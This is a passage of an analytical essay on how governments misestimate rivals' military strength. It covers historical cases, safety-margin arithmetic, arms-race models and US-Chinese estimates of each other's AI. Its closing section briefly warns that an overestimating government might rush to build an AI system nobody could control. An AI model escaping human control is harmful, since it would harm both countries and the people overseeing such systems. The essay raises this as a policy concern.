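The overestimate of Iraq helped to start a war, and other errors did harm that did not appear in any defence budget. The insurance argument, in which a government that overestimates its rival loses only the money it spends, leaves out such harm. Once planners know what kinds of harm to expect, they can repeat the original calculation with a more realistic estimate of the losses from a surplus.

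### Six cases side by side

| Case | Direction of the error | What the government did | Who paid | Did the rival react? | Time until correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Israel, 1973 and 2023 | Too low | Kept small forces at the front and relied on warning | Israeli soldiers and civilians, then taxpayers; people in Gaza after 2023 | It attacked | Hours or days |
| German atomic bomb | Too high | Built a bomb | American taxpayers; people in two Japanese cities | Germany did not know; the Soviet Union stole secrets and built its own | About two and a half years after Germany shelved its programme |
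| Bomber and missile gaps | Too high | Ordered 1,000 Minuteman missiles | American taxpayers | Possibly, by putting missiles in Cuba | About three years for bombers, nearly four for missiles |
| Soviet missiles after 1961 | Too low, then too high | Stopped at 1,000 Minutemen, later built the MX and Trident II | Mainly taxpayers | In the type of missile more than the number | About six years each time |
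| Soviet view of the United States | Too high | Expanded secret biological weapons work; put aircraft on alert in 1983 | The Soviet public | The United States did not raise its own alert in 1983 | Unclear, because important archives are closed |
| Iraq | Too low before 1991, too high by 2002 | Invaded | Iraqis above all; American soldiers and taxpayers | Iraq had already given up the weapons | About two years after the 2002 estimate |

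Enemy attacks corrected Israel's underestimates almost at once. Overestimates lasted for years, because the absence of an attack does not prove that a rival is weak. They ended when someone gained access to direct evidence: Goudsmit read captured papers, satellites photographed launch sites, and investigators searched occupied Iraq. But the low forecasts of Soviet missiles also lasted about six years, because no war tested them. How quickly an error was corrected probably depended more on whether anything tested the estimate than on whether it was too high or too low.

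Israel's own people were the first to suffer when it underestimated its rivals, while much of the harm that followed American overestimates fell on people in Japan and Iraq. The estimates did not cause all of that harm, since the decision to use the atomic bomb against Japan was a separate one. Still, an official who counts only the harm at home will understate the harm of overestimating a rival.

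Several of the errors, including those about Soviet missiles after 1961 and Iraq in 2002, were also overcorrections of earlier errors. An analyst who knows which recent failure embarrassed an intelligence agency can guess whether its next estimate will be too high or too low.

Six well-known failures cannot show how often governments make each error. Three of the six involve the same two countries, estimates that were about right do not become famous, and wars that preparation prevented leave no record. If a hundred governments each bought a safety margin, and ten of them would have been attacked without it, historians would find no wars and a hundred margins that seemed unnecessary. They could not tell which ten had prevented an attack.

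Selection bias also works in the other direction. When a government underestimates a rival that never attacks, nobody notices that its own forces were too weak, so the underestimates people remember are mostly those that ended in disaster. Nobody knows which of these two gaps in the record is larger.

Governments also misjudge themselves. A War on the Rocks article reviewing operations from the world wars to Afghanistan argues that armed forces overrate their own performance more consistently than they overrate their enemies, and with worse consequences. Overrating one's own army by 50 tanks leaves the same shortfall as underrating the enemy's by 50. Adding a safety margin to estimates of Iraq's weapons could not have corrected the Bush administration's optimism about the occupation.

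### Self-deterrence and Russia in 2022

An overestimate can also persuade a government to do too little. Modern Diplomacy's *Overestimation in Intelligence* quotes Irving Heymont, a retired American colonel, who wrote in 1967 that overestimating an enemy leads to "pricing of important policy objectives out of the market". A government that forgoes a useful action for this reason has deterred itself. According to *Rethinking the Relevance of Self-Deterrence*, a US Army War College article, strategists who study deterrence give hardly any attention to how a side deters itself.

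Early in 2022 American intelligence agencies correctly predicted that Russia would invade Ukraine, but wrongly expected Kyiv to fall. The Intercept (2022) reported that they thought this would take a week or two at most, and that the CIA was already planning to support an insurgency against a Russian occupation.

Merchant and Lee (2022) reported in *U.S. intelligence agencies review what they got wrong on Russia's invasion* that many of Russia's supposed capabilities were untested because it had not directly fought a major land war since the 1980s. Analysts knew that Russian morale was low and that the army lacked a proper corps of non-commissioned officers. But a former deputy head of American intelligence thought the analysts might have relied too much on counting equipment.

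This error also followed an earlier underestimate. In January 2014 the NATO Defense College held a conference called "Does Russia Matter?", which concluded that it mattered much less than it once had. Russia seized Crimea that spring. Renz (2023), in *Western Estimates of Russian Military Capabilities and the Invasion of Ukraine*, describes the "overcorrection" that followed, which she blames more on politicians and commentators than on specialists. In 2016 the Norwegian analyst Tor Bukkvoll warned that overestimating Russia had become the greater danger.

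In *The Russia-Ukraine War*, a report for a Washington research institute, O'Brien argues that pessimism about Ukraine restricted military aid before the invasion and delayed advanced weapons after it. Some analysts had opposed aid because they expected the war to end before the aid could help. That was a sound reason if their estimate was right. Suppose a shipment of weapons costs 1 unit and is worth 5 if Ukraine survives the first weeks and nothing otherwise. The shipment's expected value is 0.5, less than its cost, if Ukraine has a 10 percent chance of surviving, but rises to 2.5 if the chance is 50 percent.

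The high estimate of Russia's military strength was therefore cautious for a planner defending Poland, but not for one deciding whether to arm Ukraine. A planner who assumes the worst about a rival has to ask which decision the assumption will affect.

It is uncertain how much harm the overestimate did. Senator Angus King said that the United States could have helped Ukraine earlier with a better prediction, but Renz points out that this is hard to verify. She also denies that most experts on the Russian military had forecast a quick victory.

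Echevarria (2025), in *Weaponizing Risk*, goes further and rejects the charge that NATO deterred itself. He thinks Russia, a nuclear power with more at stake, deterred NATO leaders, who accepted only as much risk as their interests in Ukraine justified. To separate the two explanations, one can ask which decisions a correct estimate of the Russian army would have changed. NATO would probably still have kept its own troops out, because Russia would still have had nuclear weapons. But governments that withheld weapons because they expected Ukraine to collapse would have had good reason to send them.

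### A surplus that costs more than its price

In the original missile example, the best planning estimate was 920, but that assumed a penalty of 1 unit per surplus missile, which covered only the missile's price. Fear of acting, diverted effort or the danger of an unnecessary war could raise the penalty. At 3 units, the best estimate falls to 800. At 9 units, a surplus is as bad as a shortfall, and the best estimate falls to 600, with no safety margin. A government that ignored these additional harms would still plan for 920, and the table shows what it would lose.

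| Cost of each surplus missile (units) | Best planning estimate | Expected loss with that estimate (units) | Expected loss if the government still plans for 920 (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 920 | 360 | 360 |
| 3 | 800 | 900 | 1,008 |
| 9 | 600 | 1,800 | 2,952 |

Overlooking a moderate extra cost of 3 units, and so keeping the old estimate of 920, adds only 12 percent to the planner's expected loss, but overlooking 9 units adds 64 percent. Above 9 units, the planner should prepare for less than the best estimate. Costs can differ this much from what planners expect. Based on figures for American spending up to 2023, the war in Iraq cost about thirty times the forecast.

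### When each side answers the other

Even with a higher *o*, the rival's strength is still fixed in the calculation. If the rival reacts, its strength depends partly on the estimate. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British scientist, modelled arms races between the world wars by assuming that each country arms in proportion to what the other has. A simple version of his model shows the effect of a single mistake.

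Countries A and B each add 0.8 missiles for every missile they believe the other has added. At first neither is adding any. Then A's intelligence officers wrongly report that B has added 100, so A adds 80. B sees the 80 and adds 64, A answers with 51, B with 41, and the additions gradually shrink towards nothing. If *a* and *b* are the totals each side ends up adding:

*a* = 0.8 × (*b* + 100) and *b* = 0.8 × *a*.

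Substituting the second equation into the first gives *a* = 0.64*a* + 80, so *a* is 80/0.36, or about 222, and *b* is about 178. A's overestimate has led B to build 178 new missiles, more than the 100 A's officers had imagined. Anyone who checks the original report against B's current forces will probably think it was right, or even too low.

The result depends heavily on how strongly the two sides react.

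| Missiles each side adds for every one it thinks the other has added | A's total addition | B's total addition |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 67 | 33 |
| 0.7 | 137 | 96 |
| 0.8 | 222 | 178 |
| 0.9 | 474 | 426 |

Below about 0.7, B never builds the 100 missiles that A imagined. At 1 or above, the arms spiral continues until war, an agreement or a lack of money stops it.

A rival's reaction can make the best margin either smaller or larger. Suppose the rival adds 0.8 missiles for each one the government prepares for beyond 600. Preparing for one more missile still costs 1 unit, but it narrows a shortfall by only 0.2 missiles and so prevents 2 units of damage instead of 10. That is worthwhile only if a shortfall is more likely than not, so the government should stop at 600, where the chance is one half. If the rival adds only 0.5, the government should prepare for 1,080, more than the original 920,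 because it must also cover the missiles the rival adds in response. Its chance of a shortfall is still 20 percent instead of 10.

### Rivals that do not react

The model fails when the rival has its own reasons for building. If B ignores A, A's only loss is the 80 missiles it wasted. The number of Soviet missiles seems to have depended mostly on the arms industry and internal politics. Trachtenberg and colleagues quote a 1965 study in which Richard Foster of the Stanford Research Institute found that some new weapons provoked no reaction and others provoked only imitation. They also cite a former official, Franklin Miller, who said the Soviet Union did not follow when the United States went back to single-warhead ICBMs. A rival can also fail to react because it does not know about a weapons program, as Germany did not know about the Manhattan Project.

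Other rivals may do the opposite and cut their forces when A builds up. In *Fear Factor* (2024), the political scientist Charles Glaser distinguishes greedy states, which want more than they have, from insecure ones, which arm because they are afraid. The usual advice is to deter a greedy state with greater strength. If B gave up 0.8 missiles for every one A added, because it could no longer hope to win, A's false report of 100 would leave A with 49 more missiles and B with 39 fewer, so the overestimate would have improved A's position.

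When a rival is insecure, the steps a country takes to protect itself make the rival feel less safe, which scholars call the security dilemma. The same false report can therefore deter one rival and provoke another, so planners need to judge a rival's motives as well as its strength.

### Two conditions and a test

The political scientist Robert Jervis argued in 1978 that the severity of the security dilemma depends on whether defence is easier than attack and whether countries can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

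If defence is easier, a country can offset a dollar's worth of the rival's attacking forces for less than a dollar. Each reply can then be smaller than the move that provoked it, and the additions shrink towards zero, as they did at 0.8. If attack is easier, each reply may have to be larger than the last. Striking first may also bring an advantage, so a country that fears a surprise attack has a reason to attack first. In 1914 trenches and machine guns made defence easier, but most European leaders believed the opposite, and both sides felt pressure to move first.

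If countries can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, they can protect themselves without threatening anyone, and a country that buys offensive weapons reveals something about its aims. The accurate American missiles that alarmed Soviet officers in the early 1980s were not clearly one or the other.

Jervis also saw a danger in giving too much weight to a rival's fears. In the 1930s, British leaders followed a policy that would have suited a Germany driven only by fear. They treated Hitler as a ruler with limited grievances, partly because of how they thought the First World War had begun.

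Later scholars have questioned parts of this account. Montgomery (2006), in *Breaking out of the Security Dilemma*, points out that when defence is easier than attack, every state buys defensive weapons, so buying them reveals little about a state's motives. He thinks states can safely show peaceful intentions only when offensive and defensive weapons differ and neither attack nor defence has the advantage. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, modelled two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. They agree that states do best when defence is much easier, but find that states do worst somewhere between the two extremes rather than when attack is easiest.

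A build-up that frightens the rival may still be the right choice. Glaser (2004), in *When Are Arms Races Dangerous?*, argues that a state should arm if that is the best way to protect itself in its circumstances, even though the rival may respond with war. He calls a build-up that fails this test "suboptimal arming", which reduces the state's own security and makes war unnecessarily likely. By this test, keeping MIRVs after the ABM Treaty looks more like suboptimal arming than starting the Manhattan Project in 1942 does.

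### How a 1 percent fear can spread

Two governments that would both prefer not to arm can still end up arming. Baliga and Sjöström (2004), in *Arms Races and Negotiations*, analyse a game in which each side chooses whether to buy new weapons without knowing how nervous the other is. Nearly every kind of government prefers that nobody arms, but would arm if it thought the other side probably would. There is also a small chance that the other side will arm whatever happens.

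Suppose each side sees a 1 percent chance that the other is committed to arming. Some governments are so nervous that a 1 percent risk is enough to make them arm. If there is a 1.2 percent chance that the other side is one of these, the total chance that it arms rises to 2.2 percent. That is enough to make slightly calmer governments arm too, which raises the total to about 3.6 percent. If each new group is 1.2 times as large as the one before, the total reaches 100 percent by the seventeenth step. Both sides then arm, though each is 99 percent sure that the other is not committed to arming.

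This happens only if there are enough nervous governments at every level of risk, which Baliga and Sjöström call the multiplier condition. If each group were only 0.8 times as large as the one before, the chance would level off at 5 percent. An overestimate of the rival's hostility can therefore be harmless or disastrous, depending on how nervous the two governments are.

Talking can help even if nothing binds governments to their words. Every government wants the other side to stay unarmed, which gives it a reason to send a friendly message, but moderately nervous governments care most about matching what the other side does. In the outcome Baliga and Sjöström describe, these governments send an aggressive message. This makes the other side more likely to arm, but they then know what it will do and can match it. Relaxed governments and committed armers both send friendly messages, so a government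 that receives one knows the sender is not moderately nervous. If committed armers are rare enough, talking cuts the chance of an arms race from certainty to almost zero.

Real negotiations have a mixed record. Winston Churchill proposed a pause in British and German battleship building for 1913, and Germany refused. In 1935 Hitler agreed to limit the German fleet to 35 percent of Britain's, but he did not intend to keep his promises. Such talks also cannot help when striking first brings a large advantage, or when the danger comes from a faulty warning system.

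### How good are officials' probabilities?

A planner who uses *u*/(*u* + *o*) needs sound probabilities as well as the right costs. In *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*, Friedman (2025) tested how well officials judge probabilities. He surveyed 1,894 military officers and civilian officials from more than forty NATO members and partners who were studying at four military colleges. Each participant read 30 to 40 statements, such as the claim that NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined, and estimated the chance that each was true, for a total of 63,130 judgements.

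The officials were much too confident. Statements they gave a 90 percent chance of being true were true about 58 percent of the time, and those they gave a 10 percent chance were true 32 percent of the time. When they were completely certain, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Two-thirds of them would have scored better by answering "50 percent" to every question.

They also tended to overestimate the probability of whatever claim they were asked about. Friedman asked some officials how likely it was that Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others how likely the reverse was. The average answers to such pairs should add up to 100 percent, but across 280 questions they added up to 110. An agency that asks only "Does the rival have a secret programme?" will therefore tend to get an estimate that is too high. Friedman recommends comparing several explanations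 at once, such as whether Iraq's aluminium tubes were meant for centrifuges or rockets.

These were quick answers to a survey, and officials take more care over real decisions. Two researchers who checked 1,514 forecasts by Canadian intelligence analysts found that the analysts had too little confidence in them. But Friedman notes that first impressions influence later analysis, and that officials often have to decide quickly. Spending about two minutes reading about earlier participants' overconfidence also significantly improved officials' estimates.

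If planners in the missile example are overconfident, their range of 200 to 1,000 is too narrow. Widening it to between 0 and 1,200 raises the planning estimate from 920 to 1,080 when a surplus costs 1 unit, and from 800 to 900 when it costs 3. At 9 units the estimate stays at 600, the middle of both ranges. The more a surplus costs, the less the decision depends on the extremes, where evidence is scarcest. If officials instead believe suggestions too readily, such as the suggestion that there are hidden factories, they will put the whole range too high, and the remedy is to lower the best estimate.

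### Keeping caution cheap

A government can still err on the side of caution if it limits the harm that caution does. It can start by adding the safety margin only once and openly, and by recording how much harm officials assumed a shortfall or a surplus would do. Ministers and legislators could then dispute those assumptions without rewriting the intelligence, and would know what to recalculate when new evidence arrived. Officials should also set a date for checking the estimate, since overestimates can go untested for years. The government can do all this without showing the rival its figures.

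The form of the preparation matters as much as its size. In the missile example, a government could prepare for 600 missiles and pay 0.2 units for the capacity to quickly build each of 400 more, or 80 units in all. With timely warning, it would build exactly as many more as it needed. Without warning, it would be as exposed as if it had planned only for 600. If each surplus missile costs 1 unit, this hedge beats buying 920 missiles outright only when the chance of timely warning is above 80 percent. If each surplus missile costs 3 units, the hedge beats the best fixed plan when that chance is above 42 percent, and at 9 units the threshold is only 9 percent. These figures assume that the spare capacity alarms nobody.

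A hedge is useful only if it can take effect before the threat arrives. McNamara's Minuteman factories were a good hedge only if satellites could spot a Soviet build-up early enough for the United States to produce more missiles in response. A hedge should also be easy to reverse, so that the government can stop paying for it when its estimate of the rival's strength falls. Calling up reservists is easier to reverse than deploying a new weapon, because a weapon in service gains supporters who want to keep it.

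Defensive hedges usually alarm a rival less. A government that protects its missiles in stronger silos has less reason to fire them early, and in the late 1950s some American analysts thought both countries would be safer if the Soviet Union did this. But a rival may not see a measure as defensive. American planners responded to the Soviet missile defence around Moscow with MIRVs, which let one missile carry several warheads aimed at separate targets.

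Speed can also make a hedge look threatening. Forces that can expand or move within days are useful both to a defender who has been surprised and to an attacker planning a surprise. If the rival already fears a sudden attack, a government may do better to choose a slower hedge and spend more on reconnaissance, which would give it longer warning.

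## American and Chinese estimates of each other's AI since 2025

The United States and China lead the world in artificial intelligence (AI), and each is trying to judge how strong the other is. Satellites can photograph missile silos but not software, so outsiders mostly have to judge a rival's AI by the models its companies release. Two Chinese releases, DeepSeek's R1 in January 2025 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 in July 2026, have made Americans sharply revise their estimates. Both are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text and can answer questions, write software and carry out long tasks. Analysts usually measure the gap between the two countries in months. If the best Chinese model can do what the best American one could do eight months ago, China is eight months behind.

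### From years to months

When the American company OpenAI released ChatGPT in late 2022, some experts thought the United States was at least three years ahead of China (Chow, 2026, *As US-Chinese AI model gap narrows, what next for Washington?*). The Biden administration had just restricted China's access to the advanced chips used to train such models. Then R1, a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, came close to American models at a lower cost, and share prices fell. Estimates of the American lead shrank from years to months. Alvin Graylin, who spent 35 years building technology businesses in China for American companies, says in *Misdiagnosing the U.S.–China AI Race* that even the Chinese government had little idea what DeepSeek had achieved until then.

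R1 may have changed opinions of the gap more than the gap itself. On an index that the research group Epoch AI compiles from many test results, Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, and never by more than 14. If the index is right, the three-year estimate was badly out of date well before R1.

By the spring of 2026 many Americans had relaxed again. DeepSeek released its V4 model in April, and the Council on Foreign Relations noted that it caused far less alarm than R1 and did not show that China was catching up. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had tested a Moonshot model in November 2025 and found it the best Chinese model so far, but still behind the leading American ones. In its evaluation of V4, CAISI (2026) put the lag at about eight months.

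CAISI gives each model an ability *θ* and each task a difficulty *δ*, and assumes the model solves the task with probability 1/(1 + *e*^(*δ* − *θ*)). A model has an even chance of solving a task whose difficulty equals its ability. CAISI finds the values that best fit all the results, then checks when American models reached the Chinese model's level. V4 scored 800 on the resulting scale and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 would solve half the time, GPT-5.5 should succeed about 93 percent of the time.

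The result depended heavily on the choice of tests. On the tests DeepSeek reported, V4 looked only about two months behind. CAISI added private tests, so a developer could not easily have trained a model on the answers. V4 scored 90 percent on a well-known set of science questions, close to GPT-5.5's 96, but only 44 percent on CAISI's private software test, where GPT-5.5 scored 78. CAISI also chose its tests before seeing the results, which makes its figure more credible than DeepSeek's.

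### The shock of Kimi K3

Moonshot released Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026. Fortune (2026) reported that analysts had not expected a Chinese model this powerful until early 2027. The testing firm Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked it behind only Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) said the commanding American lead was "gone". Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington research group, wrote that K3 had overturned the usual estimate of a six-to-eight-month American lead, according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*. But he told Chow that he didn't think anybody truly knew what was going on.

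The pseudonymous analyst scaling01 pointed out in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* that the Chinese model K3 came out 37 days after Fable 5 and seven days after GPT-5.6 Sol. But K3 had not matched either model overall, so these gaps do not show that China was only a few weeks behind. K3 came first in a contest in which people judge web pages built by models. On a set of very hard mathematics problems, however, it scored about 39 percent, according to The Decoder, while some American models came close to 90.

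K3 was also weaker at hacking. In UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), British and American government testers gave it a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. K3 reached step 17 on average, while the best American models reached step 28.5. In a second test of 41 tasks, K3 never took full control of a target, while the best American models did so in 20 tasks on average. These results are preliminary and come from only a few tests. K3 still completed the whole network attack in one of ten attempts, which is a concern for companies defending their networks regardless of how far it trails the best American models.

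Other estimates ranged from "weeks" to eight months. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Kimi K3*, thought K3 was at least four months behind and probably about six, and that it did better on benchmark tests than in practical use. Bloomberg Intelligence measured the gap in performance instead of time. According to ChinaTechNews' *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026), it found that the gap had averaged 10 to 15 percent over the previous year and fell to 6 percent in June, before K3 appeared.

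By mid-September newer American models had pushed K3 from third place to ninth, according to ABC News' *As the world debates the risks of AI* (2026). In October Moonshot released an improved version, K3.1 Pro. Franzen (2026), in *Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro flirts with open weights leadership*, reported that it had overtaken OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis's main index and narrowed Moonshot's gap to the top model to three points. By early December K3.1 Pro was again 11 to 12 points behind the best American models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). On a second index, it had matched an earlier American model within 93 days.

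| Date | Source | Comparison | Gap | Interest of the source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2023 | Epoch AI | All models, on a combined index | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 | Independent research group |
| April 2026 | DeepSeek | Its own V4 model | 3–6 months | Sells the model |
| Spring 2026 | Graylin | Leading models | 2–3 months | Wants narrower export controls |
| May 2026 | CAISI | V4, on nine tests | About 8 months | Belongs to the department that approves chip exports |
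| June 2026 | Bloomberg Intelligence | Benchmark performance | 6 percent | Advises investors |
| July 2026 | Chow | New models from Moonshot and Alibaba | Weeks | Alibaba owns the newspaper |
| July 2026 | UK AISI and CAISI | K3's hacking ability | "Significantly below" the best | Government testers |
| July 2026 | Mowshowitz | K3 overall | At least 4 months, probably 6 | Independent commentator |
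| December 2026 | EconoTimes | K3.1 Pro | 93 days on one index, 11–12 points on another | News site |

The sources' interests explain little of the disagreement between these estimates. DeepSeek, for example, admitted to a longer lag than its own test results implied. Much of the disagreement comes from comparing different things. Many of the best Chinese models are open-weight, meaning anyone can download and run them, so some analysts compare open models with closed ones instead of Chinese models with American ones. Epoch AI put open models four months behind closed ones in 2026. Britain's AI Security Institute put them four to seven months behind, down from six to ten in early 2025, according to The Decoder.

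Measuring the gap in months can also hide a growing difference in ability. According to scaling01, the length of software task that AI can complete doubles about every four months. At that rate, a country eight months behind would have models that could handle tasks a quarter as long as the leader's. If the doubling time fell to two months, a country only four months behind would have the same disadvantage. Mowshowitz made this point about K3, which was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models, although AI now advanced more each month.

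Seven months is probably a reasonable best estimate of the average gap between American and Chinese AI since 2023. Someone planning for the possibility that China is closer might use four months, the smallest gap Epoch AI had found, which would give a safety margin of three months. People who say "weeks" usually don't explain whether they mean the most likely gap or the most dangerous plausible one.

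### Why public models are a poor guide to military strength

Companies often have stronger models than the ones they release. Fortune reported that the American government at first told OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to selected partners. Carlos Perez, a security expert quoted by The Cipher Brief, said that China also has models that aren't publicly available, so the real gap could be smaller or larger than it looks.

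If American companies keep a new model to themselves for *h* months before releasing it, and Chinese companies do so for *k* months, China's real lag is its lag in public releases plus *h* minus *k*. If the public lag is four months, *h* is five and *k* is one, China is really eight months behind. If *h* is one and *k* is five, the two countries are level. Neither government can easily measure how long the other country's companies wait.

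Armed forces also take years to turn a new model into an advantage in battle, so The Cipher Brief considers a lead of a few months almost meaningless militarily. The Pentagon can take more than a year to approve a model for classified work. Graylin cites reports that American forces planned recent operations against Iran with a version of Anthropic's Claude that was 20 months old. He thinks Chinese agencies approve models faster. If American forces took 20 months to adopt a model and Chinese forces took 12, a seven-month American lead in developing models would become a one-month Chinese lead in using them.

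There is not much public evidence that Chinese forces are that fast. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University studied dozens of Chinese-language journal articles on military AI. He told Lawfare that they describe difficulties with many of the parts an AI-assisted attack would need. Defense News' *Outpaced by the US, China’s military places selective bets on artificial intelligence* (2026) judged that China was behind overall, although one analyst in Taiwan thought China might be ahead in using AI to control drone swarms. That ability might matter more in a war over Taiwan than any language model.

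A government could also pretend to have better AI than it does. In the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, Belfield and Ruhl cite the AI expert Missy Cummings, who warns that advances in AI are fairly easy to fake. Other countries might then spend heavily trying to copy a capability that nobody has. Khrushchev's boast about mass-producing missiles had a similar effect on American estimates in 1959. An open-weight model is harder to fake, because outsiders can test it themselves. Cummings's warning applies more to military systems a government shows only in demonstrations and to secret models it only talks about.

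### What Americans proposed

In November 2024, two months before R1's release, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like" programme to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as people at every mental task. This was the first of the main recommendations in its annual report. The original Manhattan Project is an awkward model, because for most of its duration the rival German programme was no longer trying to build a bomb. A crash programme could still make sense if AGI gave its first owner a lasting advantage, but that would need separate evidence, because China's ability to make good language models does not establish it.

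The export controls of October 2022 were also meant to preserve an American lead. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces them partly to a small group of officials, including Tarun Chhabra. Chhabra later joined Anthropic, which competes with Chinese companies. He discussed the gap between American and Chinese AI with an OpenAI official in *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, from Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute. He may well be right about the controls, but most people with detailed knowledge of the gap have something to gain from how others see it.

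Each new estimate of the gap has supported opposite policies. Graylin argues that the narrowing gap shows the controls are failing and encouraging China to make its own chips. Others can reply that China would have caught up sooner without the controls. Axios reported that Chinese companies had obtained restricted chips through smuggling, and Anthropic has accused Moonshot and other Chinese companies of distillation, or training a model on a better model's answers. These accusations, if true, are a reason to enforce the controls more strictly. The Commerce Department has allowed about ten Chinese companies to buy Nvidia's H200 chips. None of the chips had arrived by the time of The Cipher Brief's report, because the Chinese government was steering companies towards domestic suppliers.

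Estimates of Chinese AI also affect how strictly the United States regulates its own. After K3, Axios warned that tougher safety rules could slow American companies just as China was speeding up. Fortune wrote that the release might lead to looser controls on American models or to harsher measures against Chinese ones. The Pentagon had already applied the insurance argument to military AI. According to The Cipher Brief, the Pentagon said in its January 2026 strategy that the risks of moving too slowly now outweighed those of moving imperfectly.

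Graylin doubts that regulation would give China the lead. He notes that China regulates AI heavily and is building far less computing infrastructure than the United States. He also notes that the American companies and investors who talk most about a race want lighter rules and more public money. This interest is a reason to check their claim, but doesn't make it false. If China did not slow down too, a safety rule that delayed American models by six months would use up most of a seven-month lead, but a one-week delay would hardly matter.

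### What China thinks the United States is doing

Chinese analysts have some of the same fears about the United States. Bresnick found that Chinese military writers worry that their country is behind and that the gap may be widening, though they hope to overtake the United States eventually. In *ChatGPT as a security threat* (2025), the political scientist Jinghan Zeng describes how ChatGPT's success made China anxious about losing ground and about the security of its political system. Chinese officials may see an American company's chatbot as a way to spread foreign political ideas, even if the company sees it as a product. China's minister of state security, Chen Yixin, wrote in September 2026 that "hostile forces" could use AI against the country's political system. He named Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT as examples of AI that could help find and exploit weaknesses in computer systems.

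American calls for caution do not necessarily reassure Chinese observers. In *国模沉寂两个月，Kimi K3.1 Pro挽尊了吗？*, a column on whether K3.1 Pro had restored the reputation of Chinese models, 佘宗明 (She Zongming, 2026) mocked American companies for calling for a brake on AI while releasing one model after another. The column described their complaints about distillation as darts thrown from the moral high ground. Soviet officials also distrusted an American promise of restraint after 1969, even though the United States had ended its biological weapons programme that year. Scepticism was more reasonable in the AI case because the American companies were still releasing models. One column is weak evidence of what Chinese leaders believe, and much of their own analysis is secret.

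The two governments have started to discuss AI directly. In May 2026 the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced plans for a protocol to keep non-state groups from getting the most powerful models. He said such talks were possible because the United States was "in the lead". After a summit in September, the American government announced a regular dialogue on AI and a channel for handling AI incidents, according to a report that month headlined "U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions".

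President Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. Trump said they had agreed on the need for "joint guardrails" but gave no details, while the Chinese account said AI should stay "always under human control", according to Catherine Thorbecke's "The AI arms race has a new front" (December 2026). Bessent said they had also agreed that humans must always take part in military decisions made with AI, but Voice of America reported in November that no written statement after the talks included this. The incident channel could help prevent a misunderstanding in a crisis. But none of these reports mentions a way for either country to check the other's unreleased models, so the talks have not yet made the estimates more reliable.

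### A new missile gap?

Ben Vagle thinks Americans are repeating the missile-gap mistake of the late 1950s. In *Fear of China's AI Is the New Missile Gap* (2026), he argues that people who expect China to win if American companies slow down have misjudged what China can do. In CNAS's *Scaling Laws* (2025), Jack Shanahan, a retired general who was the first head of the Pentagon's Joint AI Center, also disputed the idea of an AI arms race. He discussed his unofficial talks with Chinese experts in CNAS's *Jack Shanahan* (2026).

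The comparison with the missile gap fits some of the facts. Companies and armed forces benefit from alarm about China, as the Air Force did from alarm about Soviet missiles, and the most dramatic estimates get the most attention. But the Soviet Union had four ICBMs in 1961, when the United States had once expected up to 500. Chinese AI models exist, and outsiders have tested them. Even if China is eight months behind rather than a few weeks, that error is much smaller than the one about Soviet missiles. In 2022 Belfield and Ruhl reassured readers that the United States and its allies dominated important AI research and attracted most of the talent. By 2026, according to Graylin, researchers in China were publishing more than 40 percent of the world's AI papers.

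Other analysts think Americans underrate China because they pay too much attention to the best models. Klaassen and McDonald (2026), in *America is Running the Wrong AI Race*, argue that China may be years ahead in using AI. They point out that it has more industrial robots than the rest of the world combined and that 260 Chinese hospitals use DeepSeek. A commentary published by CNAS (2025) goes further, claiming that China is increasingly outperforming the United States and its allies in digital technology. Robots and hospital software are weak evidence of who would win a war, but a country that adopts AI well in its factories may also do so in its army.

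These views are partly compatible, because Americans could be overestimating China's best models while underestimating how widely China uses AI. Later evidence about the models could therefore prove Vagle right without proving Klaassen and McDonald wrong.

Private tests, which developers have never seen, would provide some of the best evidence about models. The fear that America's lead is vanishing will look exaggerated if Chinese models keep coming close in public rankings but stay eight months behind on private tests. It will look justified if a Chinese model comes first on private tests of mathematics, software and hacking, and stays there for more than a few weeks. The pace of Chinese progress after distillation is blocked would also be informative. She Zongming argues that K3.1 Pro proved Chinese progress did not depend on distillation, because Moonshot improved it after Anthropic strengthened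 its defences. But Moonshot could have collected answers from American models before then. Steady progress over several years, on Chinese chips and without access to American models, would be much stronger evidence that Americans had underrated China.

Neither kind of evidence would show what a laboratory was keeping secret. An accurate count of the advanced chips in Chinese data centres would at least help analysts estimate the maximum size of a hidden model, though more efficient training could partly make up for a shortage of chips. The best evidence on the military side would be which models Chinese units use, how long they took to adopt them and how well the systems work in exercises when an opponent jams their communications. American intelligence agencies may already know some of this. Before the war in Ukraine, they also knew a great deal about Russian equipment but still overestimated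 the Russian army.

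## What each error costs when the capability is advanced AI

American and Chinese estimates of each other's AI may be wrong by only a few months. An error of that size would hardly have mattered for missiles, but it could matter a great deal if AI systems begin to speed up AI research. A government that underestimated its rival might then discover the mistake too late to respond, while one that overestimated its rival might rush to build a system nobody could control, which would harm both countries.

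### How a small lead could grow

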